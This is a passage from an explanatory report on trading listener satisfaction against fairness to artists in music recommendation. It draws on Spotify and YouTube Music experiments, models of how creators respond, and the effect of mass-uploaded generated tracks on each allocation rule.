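Here $a_t$ is the playlist that listener $x_t$ got on visit $t$, $r_t$ is 1 if it satisfied her and 0 if not, $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ is the new one. For example, the old policy might have shown playlist A on 900 visits, satisfying 630 listeners, and playlist B on 100 visits, satisfying 60. To estimate how a policy that shows each playlist half the time would do, we count each satisfied listener of A as 0.5/0.9 and each satisfied listener of B as 0.5/0.1. The total is 350 + 300 = 650 over 1,000 visits, so the new policy should satisfy 65% of listeners.

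Choosing playlists for fairness alone lowered satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing for relevance alone. When the recommender maximized a weighted sum of the two, satisfaction rose with the weight on relevance. But Mehrotra and colleagues report that policies combining the two aims made recommendations substantially fairer to artists without a noticeable fall in satisfaction. This could happen if listeners often have several playlists that suit them about equally well, because a small weight on fairness would mostly affect the choice among those. Of the policies that combined the two aims, the one with the highest satisfaction guaranteed a minimum relevance and used fairness only to choose among the playlists that met it.

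Adapting the weight to each listener's tolerance for less popular music worked better than using one weight for everyone. The earlier example of Ana and Ben shows why. Taking a quarter of an hour from each of them for the newcomer reduces satisfied listening by 0.125 hours, because Ben likes the newcomer's song much less than the band's. Taking the whole half hour from Ana reduces it by only 0.05 hours and gives the newcomer the same exposure.

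### The 2020 bandit

Two years later, Spotify researchers tested a bandit with several objectives on simulated data and on the company's own music data. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020) describe it in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3*. For each possible recommendation, the bandit predicts a separate reward for each objective, such as clicks or streaming time. It combines these rewards with a generalized Gini index, which gives the most weight to the lowest reward, and uses the result to set the probability of each recommendation. It then draws a recommendation using those probabilities, records the listener's response and updates its predictions.

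Optimizing four measures of listener activity together improved each one more than optimizing it alone. With unlimited data this couldn't happen, because a system that maximizes only clicks should get at least as many clicks as one with other aims. The additional measures probably helped the bandit algorithm learn faster from limited data. When the researchers added exposure by gender as a competing objective, the gender exposure measure improved significantly with no loss on the listener measures.

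The Gini index in this experiment gives the most weight to the worst-performing objective, whereas the version for creators gives the most weight to the least-heard artist. Its weights therefore depend heavily on the units used for each objective. If streaming time is in minutes and exposure is a fraction between 0 and 1, exposure will nearly always be the lower number and get the larger weight.

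### How Mostra chooses a track

Mostra is the most fully described of Spotify's experiments. Its data cover 10 million users and more than 500 million radio-like listening sessions over seven days. It reorders the tracks in a session to serve four objectives:

| Objective | A track counts if |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | the listener played it without skipping |
| Exposure | the artist is "emerging", for example in the middle half of artists by popularity |
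| Discovery | the listener has never played anything by the artist |
| Boost | the platform wants to promote it, for instance because of a trend or to honour an artist |

A neural network first estimates a match value $r_t$ for every track $t$ in the session. Mostra then fills the list one place at a time. If $\hat r$ is the highest match value among the remaining tracks, it discards every track except those with

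$$\frac{\hat r-r_t}{\hat r}<\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. It scores the tracks that remain by

$$r_t+\frac1n\sum_j\sqrt{N_j(t)},$$

where $n$ is the place to fill and $N_j(t)$ is the number of tracks in the list, including $t$, that count towards objective $j$. The sum covers exposure, discovery and boost. Because of the square root, a second track for the same objective adds less than the first. (Mostra actually builds several lists in parallel and keeps the most promising, but the scoring is the same.)

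Suppose Mostra has to choose the third track for Ana, and the first two are by emerging artists she already knows. Four tracks remain:

| Track by | Match value | Counts towards | Below the best by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established band | 0.90 | nothing | 0% | $0.90+\sqrt2/3=1.37$ |
| Vera | 0.86 | exposure | 4.4% | $0.86+\sqrt3/3=1.44$ |
| Jazz trio | 0.84 | discovery | 6.7% | $0.84+(\sqrt2+1)/3=1.64$ |
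| Newcomer | 0.76 | exposure and discovery | 15.6% | $0.76+(\sqrt3+1)/3=1.67$ |

The newcomer has the highest score, but a tolerance of 0.10 excludes the newcomer's track, so the jazz trio gets the place. At 0.05 the trio is excluded too and Vera gets the place, and at 0.01 only the band is left. If Mostra counted tracks instead of using the square root, Vera would beat the trio by 1.86 to 1.84 at a tolerance of 0.10, and Ana would hear a third emerging artist in a row.

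Near the top of the list, the tolerance effectively sets the trade-off. The trio gains 0.33 from being new to Ana, while match values within the 0.10 tolerance can differ by at most 0.09, so match value hardly affects the choice among the tracks within the tolerance. The tolerance also guarantees that the $k$-th track Mostra picks has more than $1-\varepsilon$ times the match value of the $k$-th best track in the session, because tracks it passes over stay available for later places. This guarantee applies only to predicted satisfaction.

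### What the tolerance cost

Bugliarello and colleagues scored each method on the first five places of its lists, giving earlier places more weight. A score of 100 means that no other order of the session's tracks would have done better on the objective being scored. The baseline, SetRank, orders tracks by predicted satisfaction alone.

| Method | Satisfaction | Boost | Exposure | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
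| SetRank (baseline) | 68.8 | 29.0 | 45.6 | 17.0 |
| Mostra, tolerance 0.01 | 69.6 | 31.1 | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| Mostra, tolerance 0.05 | 67.7 | 36.8 | 51.1 | 21.1 |
| Mostra, tolerance 0.10 | 66.3 | 39.8 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.01 | 69.5 | 31.4 | 47.2 | 16.9 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 64.9 | 45.2 | 61.5 | 26.9 |
| Changed training labels | 53.7 | 40.4 | 70.1 | 48.8 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, satisfaction was 1.6% below the baseline, exposure was 12% higher and discovery 24% higher. At 0.10, satisfaction was 3.6% lower, exposure 18% higher and discovery 41% higher. At 0.01, discovery fell slightly. (The paper's text mentions a 10% gain in discovery alongside a 1.2% gain in satisfaction, but none of its main results for Mostra shows that combination.)

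The small rise in satisfaction at a tolerance of 0.01 probably comes from the neural network, not the rule. When Bugliarello and colleagues optimized Mostra for satisfaction alone, it already beat the baseline by more than a point. Relative to that version, the rule lowers satisfaction by more than 2 points at a tolerance of 0.05 and by about 3.5 points or more at 0.10.

Changing the training labels lowered listener satisfaction by 15 points, by far the largest drop of any method. A finished track scored one, plus one for each of the other three objectives it met, so a track that met all three counted four times as much as one that met none. Labels that gave the other objectives less weight would presumably have lowered satisfaction less, so this result is evidence against these labels more than against the method.

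The weighted sum adds a fixed bonus for each objective to any track with a match value above 0.5. Bugliarello and colleagues argue that Mostra gives finer control, but in their results it has little advantage in the trade-off itself. A service could use the weighted sum with a weight of 0.1 in a random 69% of sessions and 0.01 in the rest. Average satisfaction would be 66.3, the same as for Mostra at 0.10, with almost the same discovery and about three points more exposure. Mostra's tolerance does protect listeners from individual bad picks. With a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum would choose a boosted track with a match value of 0.51 over an ordinary one at 0.95.

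### Why emerging artists cost little and discoveries cost more

In a sample of 100 million sessions, Bugliarello and colleagues found that satisfaction was uncorrelated with the share of tracks by emerging artists and negatively correlated with the share of discoveries. Reordering the sessions showed the same pattern. When Mostra optimized only for satisfaction and exposure, at a tolerance of 0.05, exposure rose by 6 points and satisfaction stayed about a point above the baseline, close to its level when Mostra optimized for satisfaction alone. In sessions with only one kind of promoted track, satisfaction fell only when that kind was discoveries.

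Part of the reason is the definition of "emerging". If it covers the middle half of artists by popularity, many listeners will already know and like some of them, and Mostra can choose those. Most sessions also had only a small share of discoveries, which left less choice. The result is little evidence of how much worse the service would be for listeners if it promoted the least popular quarter of artists, and a completely unknown musician is a discovery for nearly everyone.

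Discovery may also seem to lower satisfaction more than it does when satisfaction is measured by skips, because people skip unfamiliar songs more readily. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues asked people about recommendation lists from two methods of reducing popularity bias, and found that neither lowered satisfaction with the lists. The method that promoted less popular items made the lists less familiar, which gave people a feeling of discovery that could raise their satisfaction. But people can approve of a list without wanting to hear it every morning, so the study doesn't show that discovery has no downside for listeners.

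### What logs cannot show

Reweighting fails for a playlist that the old policy never showed, because the formula divides by zero. Playlists that it rarely showed get huge weights, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. In the example, B's satisfaction rate rests on only 100 visits and could easily be off by five percentage points. Ranganathan and colleagues had a related problem at YouTube Music when they used such weights to train a model. Training was unstable even after they capped the weights, so they never tested that model on listeners.

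Mostra's evaluation has a different weakness. It assumes that a listener who finished a track would have finished it anywhere in the list, but she might have skipped Vera's song if it had come straight after a loud one. The logs also contain only tracks the service had already offered. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) describes the same gap in MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, which can't show how people would have responded to other recommendations. Sessions also averaged only about two interactions, so the first five places must often have held every track. Reordering those sessions changes which artist comes first but not which artists are on the list.

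Logs also don't show how the rest of the system will react. A replay of YouTube Music's boost for recent releases could have counted the extra appearances but would have missed the demotions that cancelled them within days. Results from logs often fail to hold in live use for simpler reasons too. Ranganathan and colleagues cite a large study of the search engine Baidu in which better predictions of clicks on logged data didn't easily lead to better results for users.

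### What live tests add

A live test, or A/B test, compares the behavior of two random groups of listeners, one under the new rule and one under the old. Mehrotra, in *Multi-objective diversification via Submodular Counterfactual Scoring for Track Sequencing on Spotify*, reports that a large live test showed the value of Mostra's approach to balancing several objectives. That result is encouraging for balancing objectives, but it doesn't show how much listeners lose in the process.

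YouTube Music's tests from 2026 do include figures for listeners. Several of the tests used a component that estimates how uncertain the model is about each item. The table shows changes compared with the unmodified homepage, and "unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Change | New releases, first day | Music new to the listener | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
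| Boost recent releases when ranking | unclear | unclear | unclear | −0.28% |
| Spread the list over release dates | unclear | unclear | −1.17% | unclear |
| Give recent days more weight in training | unclear | +0.91% | −0.27% | unclear |
| Correct for position and device | unclear | +4.70% | +0.79% | unclear |
| Add the uncertainty component, unused | +5.32% | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Boost uncertain items when ranking | +7.75% | unclear | −0.95% | unclear |
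| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |

The losses of overall engagement look much smaller than Mostra's but can't be compared with them directly, because these are percentages of activity on a whole homepage and Mostra's are based on a score for ordering tracks in a session. The tests also show that helping one kind of neglected music can harm another. Giving uncertain items more weight in training raised engagement with brand-new releases but lowered engagement with music new to the listener. The model was most uncertain about items that nobody had played yet, which are mainly new releases and seldom older songs that a particular listener doesn't know.

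The effects of separate changes don't simply add up either. Combining that change with the correction for position reduced the gain for first-day releases to about 2%, which could be due to chance, and still lowered homepage engagement by 0.43%. That test ran for one week instead of two.

Adding the uncertainty component without using its output raised engagement with first-day releases by 5.32%. Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they suggest that training the additional component may change what the rest of the model learns. Boosting uncertain items may therefore have contributed only about 2.4 percentage points of the 7.75% gain that would have been attributed to it without this test.

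A two-week live test is too short to show whether people discover a favourite band or cancel their subscriptions. The model is too large to train on the test group's data alone, so the test can't fully show how the system would learn if every listener had the new rule. The effect on artists is even harder to measure, because Vera has listeners in both groups, and a rule that helps her when applied to 1% of listeners may work differently when applied to all of them. YouTube Music didn't make any of its changes specifically to help emerging artists, so they are better evidence of how a live system reacts than of what listeners lose under provider fairness.

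### Choosing the trade-off weight

A service can start by running its rule at several settings and working out the price of each step. In Mostra's results, moving from a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.05 costs 1.90 points of satisfaction for 4.58 points of exposure, or 0.41 per point. Moving from 0.05 to 0.10 costs 1.33 for 2.72, or 0.49 per point. If the service maximizes

$$F=\text{satisfaction}+\lambda\cdot\text{exposure},$$

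it should choose 0.05 when $\lambda$ is between 0.41 and 0.49, a smaller tolerance when $\lambda$ is lower and a larger one when it is higher. These prices charge the whole loss of satisfaction to exposure, although discovery and boost rose too. Emerging artists alone cost much less, so the service should price each objective separately.

The experiments only measure the trade-off, and someone still has to decide whether a point of exposure is worth 0.45 points of satisfaction. People who find that question too abstract may prefer to set the largest acceptable loss for listeners and then help creators as much as possible within that limit. A near-tie rule is easy to defend under this approach. The 2018 results showed a gain in fairness without a noticeable loss of satisfaction, and the 2022 results showed only a small loss from recommending emerging artists. Both suggest that such a rule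 can help creators.

A live test should then confirm the loss, and the service should look at the whole margin of error, because a test that finds "no significant loss" may simply have been too small to detect one. YouTube Music's correction for position changed homepage engagement by −0.04%, with a margin from −0.18% to +0.09%, so the company can be fairly confident that the loss is below 0.2%. That precision took millions of daily visitors. A smaller service would have to run the test longer or accept more doubt.

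The weight should differ between listeners where the service knows their tastes well enough, as in the 2018 experiment. The service also needs to recheck it after the model or the catalogue changes. Mehrotra and Carterette similarly point out that when a model is trained on several objectives, weights fixed at the start can stop being the best later.

### Signs of a badly set weight

The bonus weight is probably far too high if doubling it changes almost nothing. Raising the bonus in Spotify's weighted sum from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered satisfaction from 69.5 to 64.9, and raising it to 0.5 lowered satisfaction to 61.2. Doubling it to 1.0 had hardly any further effect, because at 0.5 every promoted track with a match value above one half already outranked every ordinary track.

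Another sign of an excessive weight is that listeners see more promoted tracks but play a smaller share of them. Bugliarello and colleagues checked for this by counting the promoted tracks in the first five places and how many of those people had streamed. Both the number of promoted tracks and the share streamed rose under Mostra. If the extra exposure disappears after a week or two, other parts of the system are probably cancelling the rule's effect, and a larger weight may just make them counteract it more strongly.

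A small average loss can include a serious loss for a few people. A 2% fall in average satisfaction could mean that everyone loses 2%, or that a tenth of listeners lose 20% and the rest lose nothing. Services should also watch for people who give up on recommendations and search for music themselves. Ranganathan and colleagues cite research on Spotify which found that listeners whose tastes became more diverse tended to move away from algorithmic recommendations, so some of the people who leave may have become more adventurous rather than dissatisfied. Comparing them with listeners who never had the new rule would help to show how much of the change is due to the rule.

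Finally, the service should check which objective gains most from the listeners' loss. At a tolerance of 0.10, Mostra raised exposure by 18% for emerging artists and by 38% for content the service was promoting. If a company describes such a rule as support for new musicians, it has given its own promotions too much weight.

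## How creators respond to the rule

The rules compared so far divide listening among a fixed set of creators. Over months and years, though, musicians join or leave a service, decide how much work to put into a song, and move towards styles that get heard. The rule a service picks therefore also affects what music its catalogue will contain later.

### Three creators and a threshold

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a small example in which creators leave. Three groups of listeners get one recommendation each, with these match values:

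| Listeners | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group 2 (100 people) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Group 3 (10 people) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A creator who gets a share $E$ of all recommendations stays with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(E-0.10)}}.$$

A creator's chance of staying rises steeply with their share of the exposure. A creator with 5% has less than a 1% chance, one with 10% has an even chance, and one with 15% almost certainly stays.

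Giving each group its favourite creator satisfies 189 of the 210 listeners on average, the most possible. But Creator 2 gets under 5% of the exposure and Creator 3 gets none, so both almost certainly leave. Group 3 then gets Creator 1 instead, and its match value falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Suppose the service guarantees every creator 15%, or 31.5 listeners. Creator 2 already has the ten people in group 3, and the service can find the other 21.5 in group 2, at a loss of 0.5 each. Hardly anyone wants to hear Creator 3, so its listeners have to come from groups 1 and 2, at a loss of 0.9 each. The number of satisfied listeners falls to about 150, and nearly three quarters of the loss comes from promoting Creator 3.

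De Pasquale and colleagues propose a floor that depends on demand. If $N_c$ is the number of listeners who get creator $c$, and $q_c$ is again the creator's total match value, the service requires

$$N_c\ge\varepsilon\,q_c.$$

Here $q_c$ is 182, 59 and 1 for the three creators. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.53 gives Creator 2 the same 31.5 listeners and Creator 3 about half a listener. About 178 listeners are satisfied. At its highest setting, this floor becomes the proportional exposure rule. It shares that rule's weakness, since a newcomer whom the model underrates gets a low floor. De Pasquale and colleagues add that a uniform floor may be better if creators improve once they have an audience.

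A musician won't quit over one bad day, so the service can meet the floor over a month. It adds a bonus to her match value in proportion to how far she is behind schedule:

$$\tilde v_{uc}=v_{uc}+\gamma\,\max(0,\ \text{exposure due by now}-\text{exposure so far}).$$

If jazz fans listen mostly at weekends, a jazz trio can catch up then, when recommending it costs listeners little.

### When keeping a creator pays listeners back

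De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance over time, but their example supports this less than it seems to. After Creators 2 and 3 leave, everyone hears Creator 1, which satisfies 182 listeners. Keeping Creator 2 with the demand-based floor satisfies 178 every month. The floor makes Group 3 much better off, but slightly fewer listeners are satisfied overall.

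This result depends on the size of group 3 and on how long the support has to last. With 20 people in group 3 instead of 10, the floor would satisfy about 191 listeners, compared with 184 without Creator 2. If one month of extra exposure won Creator 2 a lasting following, the service could go back to its original recommendations and satisfy 189 listeners a month instead of 182. It would then take less than two months to make up the 11 it lost.

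Supporting a creator helps listeners overall if enough of them would miss her and the support is small or temporary. It doesn't help them if she would have stayed anyway, or if, like Vera, she sounds just like two hundred others. A permanent subsidy for a creator with a small audience may still be right, but only on grounds of fairness.

Nobody measured the retention curve in this example. Musicians who quit usually leave their recordings on the service, so listeners lose only the songs those musicians would have made later.

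### Choosing a style

Creators can also adapt instead of leaving, and researchers model this as a game. The service commits to a rule, and each creator then chooses a style, a level of quality or a number of tracks. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no creator could do better by changing only her own.

Suppose 70 listeners want pop, 30 want jazz, and two musicians can each play either. The service recommends each listener's best match and splits ties equally. If both musicians play pop, each gets 35 listeners, and switching to jazz would bring only 30. Both stay with pop, and the jazz fans get nothing they like. If a third musician joined and all three played pop, each would get about 23 listeners, so one would switch to jazz and every listener would get music they like.

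In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) calculate how much listeners can lose this way when the service offers each of them the $K$ best matches. They assume that the service knows how well each track matches each listener, and that a listener's choice from the list depends partly on chance, such as her mood. In their model, creators earn in proportion to the satisfaction they provide and learn by trial and error, well enough that no single fixed style would have served them better in the long run.

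Under these assumptions, listeners always lose less than half of the best possible total satisfaction to competition. Longer recommendation lists lower this limit slowly. When chance plays a small part, the limit falls from 50% with one recommendation to 46% with five. In small simulations with five creators, the worst loss fell from 42% to 30%.

The assumption about how creators earn matters most. Suppose a musician can make background music, which 60 people would play with a match value of 0.1, or jazz, which 40 people would play with a match value of 1. She makes jazz and satisfies 40 listeners if she is paid for satisfaction, but makes background music and satisfies six if she is paid for exposure. Yao and colleagues prove that when creators compete for exposure alone, the loss of listener satisfaction can come arbitrarily close to total. Royalties per play are closer to payment for exposure,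 so the reassuring result may not apply to music.

### Creators who follow the model's mistakes

Musicians who adapt to a recommender adapt to its estimate of what people like. The estimate can be wrong because it treats random plays as real preferences (variance) or because it smooths away what is distinctive about a listener (a form of bias). Engineers balance these errors through regularization, a penalty $\lambda$ that shrinks the estimates, especially for kinds of music with few tracks in the data.

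Suppose a listener's taste is 0.8 for pop and 0.6 for folk, and the catalogue has nine pop tracks and one folk track. Without random noise, $\lambda=1$ gives estimates of 0.72 and 0.30, while $\lambda=9$ gives 0.40 and 0.06. With a fixed catalogue this does no harm, because pop still ranks first and she prefers it. But musicians who can blend the two styles will make the blend that scores best on the estimates. On a scale where a perfect blend has a match value of 1, theirs has 0.97 with the weaker penalty ($\lambda=1$) and 0.88 with the stronger one ($\lambda=9$).

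Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, study this in a model with one listener and two kinds of content, mainstream and niche. They prove that, under mild conditions, if the listener prefers mainstream content, a service should regularize less when creators adapt than when they don't. If the listener prefers niche content, regularization should be weak whether or not creators adapt. Their results on film ratings and Amazon reviews were consistent with this, but the experiments used simulated creators. The finding is a reason to retest regularization strength, which engineers normally choose for accuracy on past data.

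### Effort and newcomers

Exposure can also reward effort. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) model a platform that ranks equally able creators by quality and promises each rank a share of the exposure. Better work takes more effort. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality level at random, because if she settled on one level, a rival could do slightly better and take her place.

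The table shows what happens with three musicians if all the exposure together is worth 1 and work of quality $q$ costs $q$.

| Exposure for first, second and third | Average quality made | Average quality heard |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Equal shares | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row has an exposure floor of 10%. A musician who gets at least 10% of the exposure whatever she does has less reason to work, so quality falls. If exposure is split equally, nobody makes any effort.

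Golrezaei and colleagues prove that giving the top-ranked creator everything maximizes the quality people hear. If the goal is to maximize the average quality of everything made, and each improvement is harder to make than the last, a platform should give equal shares to everyone except the lowest-ranked creator. For any mixture of the two goals, the best rule gives the top-ranked creator at least as much as any other, equal shares to those in the middle, and nothing to the lowest-ranked.

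This is a serious objection to unconditional floors, but the model suits music poorly because it assumes that all listeners agree on quality. When tastes differ, letting the best creator win each listener is just sorting by match value. The model also assumes that creators have equal ability. A prize for first place doesn't encourage a beginner who can't overtake a star however hard she works.

Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, examine who can join such a contest. When rewards depend on rank and their total is fixed, a newcomer with the same costs as the established creators can't expect a profit if those creators carry on as before and the new last place earns nothing. When rewards are proportional to quality, entry depends on the cost of making very low-quality work. In one example, two established creators each make work of quality 0.5. The first small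 step in quality would earn a third creator at a rate of 1 but cost her at a rate of 4, so she stays out. A proportional rule admits creators whose costs for poor work are low enough, which matters far more once software can make the tracks.

Zhu and colleagues also consider an entry fee that goes back into the rewards. In a case with three creators, where the top two had shared the rewards equally, a suitable fee raises the expected quality of the best work from 0.45 to 0.60. The losers get their fee back, so it works like a deposit. In a simulation with 30 creators and proportional rewards, higher fees always lowered total quality, though moderate fees improved measures that gave more weight to the best work. Even a refundable deposit could keep out musicians with no savings, and the model doesn't include them.

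### Recommending a song for the sake of the next one

A service may do better to recommend a song to someone who won't enjoy it much, if the exposure encourages the musician to do better work for her fans. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, call this an attention subsidy. In simplified form, the platform recommends the work if

$$(vq-c)+\Delta q\sum_k v_k>0.$$

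Here $q$ is the quality of the work, $v$ is how much the listener values quality, and $c$ is the value to her of the attention the work takes. The second term is the improvement $\Delta q$ from one more listener, multiplied by its total value to the creator's interested audience. Suppose Vera's song is worth 0.1 less to a listener than the attention it takes. If gaining that listener leads Vera to make her music worth 0.0002 more to each of 1,000 fans, the fans gain 0.2 in total, which exceeds the listener's loss of 0.1, so the recommendation is worthwhile.

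These subsidies go to different creators than an exposure floor would help. Creators get nothing until their ability reaches a certain level, where the amount jumps from zero to something substantial. Chen and colleagues call this jump an attention cliff. The most able creators are also shown to people who don't care for their kind of content. In the model, which covers social media funded by advertising, the platform can't observe creators' ability or how much viewers value quality, so it supports fewer creators than it would with full information and may lose whole niche categories.

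The person who hears Vera's song gives up some enjoyment for the sake of other people's, so the service would need good evidence that musicians respond as the model assumes.

Creators may also respond by changing how much they produce. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) finds that more precise matching satisfies users better in the short term but reduces output. Suppose two musicians have the same number of fans, and each gets a share $s$ of her own fans' listening and $1-s$ of the other's. If every track costs the same to make, equilibrium output is proportional to $s(1-s)$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts output by 64%, because extra tracks then win few of the other musician's fans.

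Yao and colleagues count total output as a sign of a platform's long-term health. That makes sense for a site that depends on fresh posts, but Yao and colleagues distinguish Spotify from those sites. A listener who can already choose from a hundred million songs gains little from having more, so increasing output is a poor reason to make music recommendations less precise.

### Do creators react?

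The most direct evidence comes from short video. In 2022 an Asian platform raised the ranking of videos by randomly chosen creators with fewer than a thousand followers. CUHK Business School puts the number of boosted creators at more than 480,000. Hu, Huang and Zhang report in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that these creators got 266% more exposure than the control group and made 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality. Creators did respond, but their output rose far less than their exposure. They also gained 290% more new followers, which suggests that temporary support can have lasting benefits. The effects were larger for small creators who were already relatively popular.

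People vary widely in how much they respond to engagement with their posts. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in which the company showed some of their posts more often for two weeks. Most users hardly changed their behaviour. One extra like, reply or share led the average user to spend about 8 more seconds on the site, but the most responsive 1% each spent over two minutes more.

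Srinivasan (2023) studied a much bigger event and found a much stronger reaction. People whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. A field experiment on Reddit, which added AI-written comments to posts, also increased production. In both cases the first bit of attention had the largest effect, which favours spreading exposure widely. The video experiment instead favours supporting people who already have some audience. Both could be true if a first audience encourages beginners while experienced creators find it easier to produce more.

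Some evidence is only indirect. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment that hid some popular creators from a group of viewers, who watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos of their own. Few people who use a music service are musicians, so the effect on uploads would be far weaker there. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) shows that earnings on the membership site Patreon are extremely concentrated, but its data can't separate the effect of recommendations from differences between creators.

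None of these studies is about musicians on a streaming service, and the Spotify and YouTube Music experiments described earlier measured how listeners reacted, not what artists recorded afterwards. Musicians may react far more slowly than video creators, because an album can take a year to make while a video can take an afternoon. They may also care more about concerts than about plays. Some musicians probably respond to exposure, but the evidence is too limited to estimate a retention curve or $\Delta q$.

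### Why a test on listeners misses all this

In a live test, the listeners under the new rule $\pi_1$ and those under the old rule $\pi_0$ choose from the same catalogue $C$, so the test measures

$$S(\pi_1,C)-S(\pi_0,C),$$

whereas the service wants to know

$$S(\pi_1,C_1)-S(\pi_0,C_0),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the catalogues that would develop if everyone had the new rule or the old one.

Suppose the new rule would give Vera 100 more hours of listening a month, enough for her to record another album. A test on 1% of listeners gives her only one more hour, so she probably doesn't record it. If she does, the album reaches listeners both in and outside the test, so comparing the two groups still won't reveal the benefit. Running the test for longer or on more people doesn't fix this.

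In its other experiment, the video platform removed half of small creators' videos from some viewers' recommendations. Those viewers watched 0.33% more on average, though the most active among them watched less. The average can be misleading as a reason to cut small creators' exposure for everyone, because these creators still had their usual audience outside the test group. The experiment therefore couldn't show how many would stop making videos if the cut applied to all viewers.

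Randomizing creators instead of listeners reveals how creators react, but the boosted creators compete for plays with the creators they are compared to. Suppose ten musicians have 10 plays each, and boosting five of them raises their plays to 12 each while the others fall to 8. The groups then differ by 4 plays per musician, although the boosted musicians gained only 2, and boosting all ten equally would change nothing. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) show in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Recommender Interference* that this competition can severely bias the usual comparison, and they correct for it with a model of how the recommender chooses between creators. Mummalaneni and colleagues likewise warn that their comparison doesn't show what would happen if the platform boosted everyone.

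A service could instead apply the new rule to all listeners in some countries and keep the old one in others, then compare how many local musicians release new music. This test works best where people mostly play music from their own country. It would have to run for a year or more, since an artist who gives up in the spring may still release songs in the autumn that she had already finished.

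## What happens to each rule when tracks cost almost nothing to make

In most models of competing creators, a musician who wants more exposure has to do more or better work, and the effort this takes limits how much music she makes. Song generators nearly remove this limit, because someone who wants more exposure can upload another thousand tracks. Some rules for dividing plays still work in this situation and others fail, as the example of Iris, Jonas and Kim shows.

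### Ten generated tracks join the catalogue

Suppose an uploader adds ten generated tracks, each with a match value of 0.6. They suit listeners less well than Iris's music (0.9) or Jonas's (0.8) but better than Kim's (0.3). The service still has 100 plays to divide.

Proportional exposure gives Iris 100 times her match value divided by the sum of all match values. If each of $N$ generated tracks counts as a separate creator, she gets

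$$E_{\text{Iris}}=\frac{90}{2+0.6N}.$$

When the uploader has ten tracks, Iris's plays fall from 45 to about 11. Jonas gets 10, Kim gets fewer than 4 and the uploader gets 75. The number of plays that satisfy the listener falls from 77 to 64, because most plays now go to middling tracks. If the ten tracks count as one creator with a match value of 0.6, Iris keeps about 35 plays, the uploader gets 23, and 73 plays satisfy the listener.

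The table applies both ways of counting to the other rules.

| Rule | Iris before | Iris, ten creators | Iris, one uploader | Satisfied before | Satisfied, ten creators | Satisfied, one uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener satisfaction alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted sum with $\log(x+10)$, $\lambda=2$ | 93 | 93 | 93 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Weighted sum with $\log(x+10)$, $\lambda=10$ | 64 | 22 | 55 | 85 | 69 | 81 |
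| Floor of 10 plays | 80 | impossible | 70 | 83 | impossible | 80 |
| Proportional exposure | 45 | 11 | 35 | 77 | 64 | 73 |
| Generalized Gini, $\lambda=0.5$ | 50 | 100 | 50 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Equal shares | 33 | 8 | 25 | 67 | 62 | 65 |

A floor of $f$ plays for each of $m$ creators is possible only if $fm$ is no more than the total number of plays. With a floor of 10, the service can support at most ten creators. Seven generated profiles would bring Iris down to the same 10 plays as everyone else, and an eighth would make the guarantee impossible to keep. On a real service, even a small guarantee would take up many plays. If Deezer promised 100 plays to each of the nearly 90,000 generated tracks it receives a day, it would need nearly 9 million plays a day for them.

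The service could lower the guaranteed minimum number of plays as more creators arrive, as FairRec does, but the uploader would still collect most of the guaranteed plays. If the service reserves half of all plays for this guarantee and divides them equally, he gets 38 of every 50 reserved plays.

The worst-off rule and the Nash product among artists both give equal shares here, which makes them the most exposed to mass uploading. An uploader with ten tracks gets 77% of the plays, and one with a hundred gets 97%. Proportional exposure takes match value into account, but a large number of tracks can make up for low match values. A thousand tracks with a match value of only 0.05 would get 96% of the plays, and fewer than 8 plays in 100 would satisfy the listener.

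Under the generalized Gini rule with $\lambda=0.5$, adding the generated tracks shifts all 50 of Jonas's plays to Iris, even though the generated tracks get no plays themselves. Moving a play from Iris to Jonas still reduces satisfied plays by 0.1, but it now adds only $0.5/13=0.04$ to the creator term instead of $0.5/3=0.17$, because the unheard profiles occupy the ranks with the largest weights.

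### When a concave sum gives protection

The weighted sum with an offset seemed the best starting point for a large service, but whether it still works when generated tracks flood the service depends on $\lambda$. A creator's first play earns a bonus of at most $\lambda/10$. At $\lambda=2$ the bonus is 0.2, and a generated track would need a match value above 0.72 to get any plays, however many such tracks there are. At $\lambda=10$ the bonus is 1, equal to the whole range of match values. The uploader then gets 63 plays with ten tracks and about 93 with an unlimited number, while Iris gets about four.

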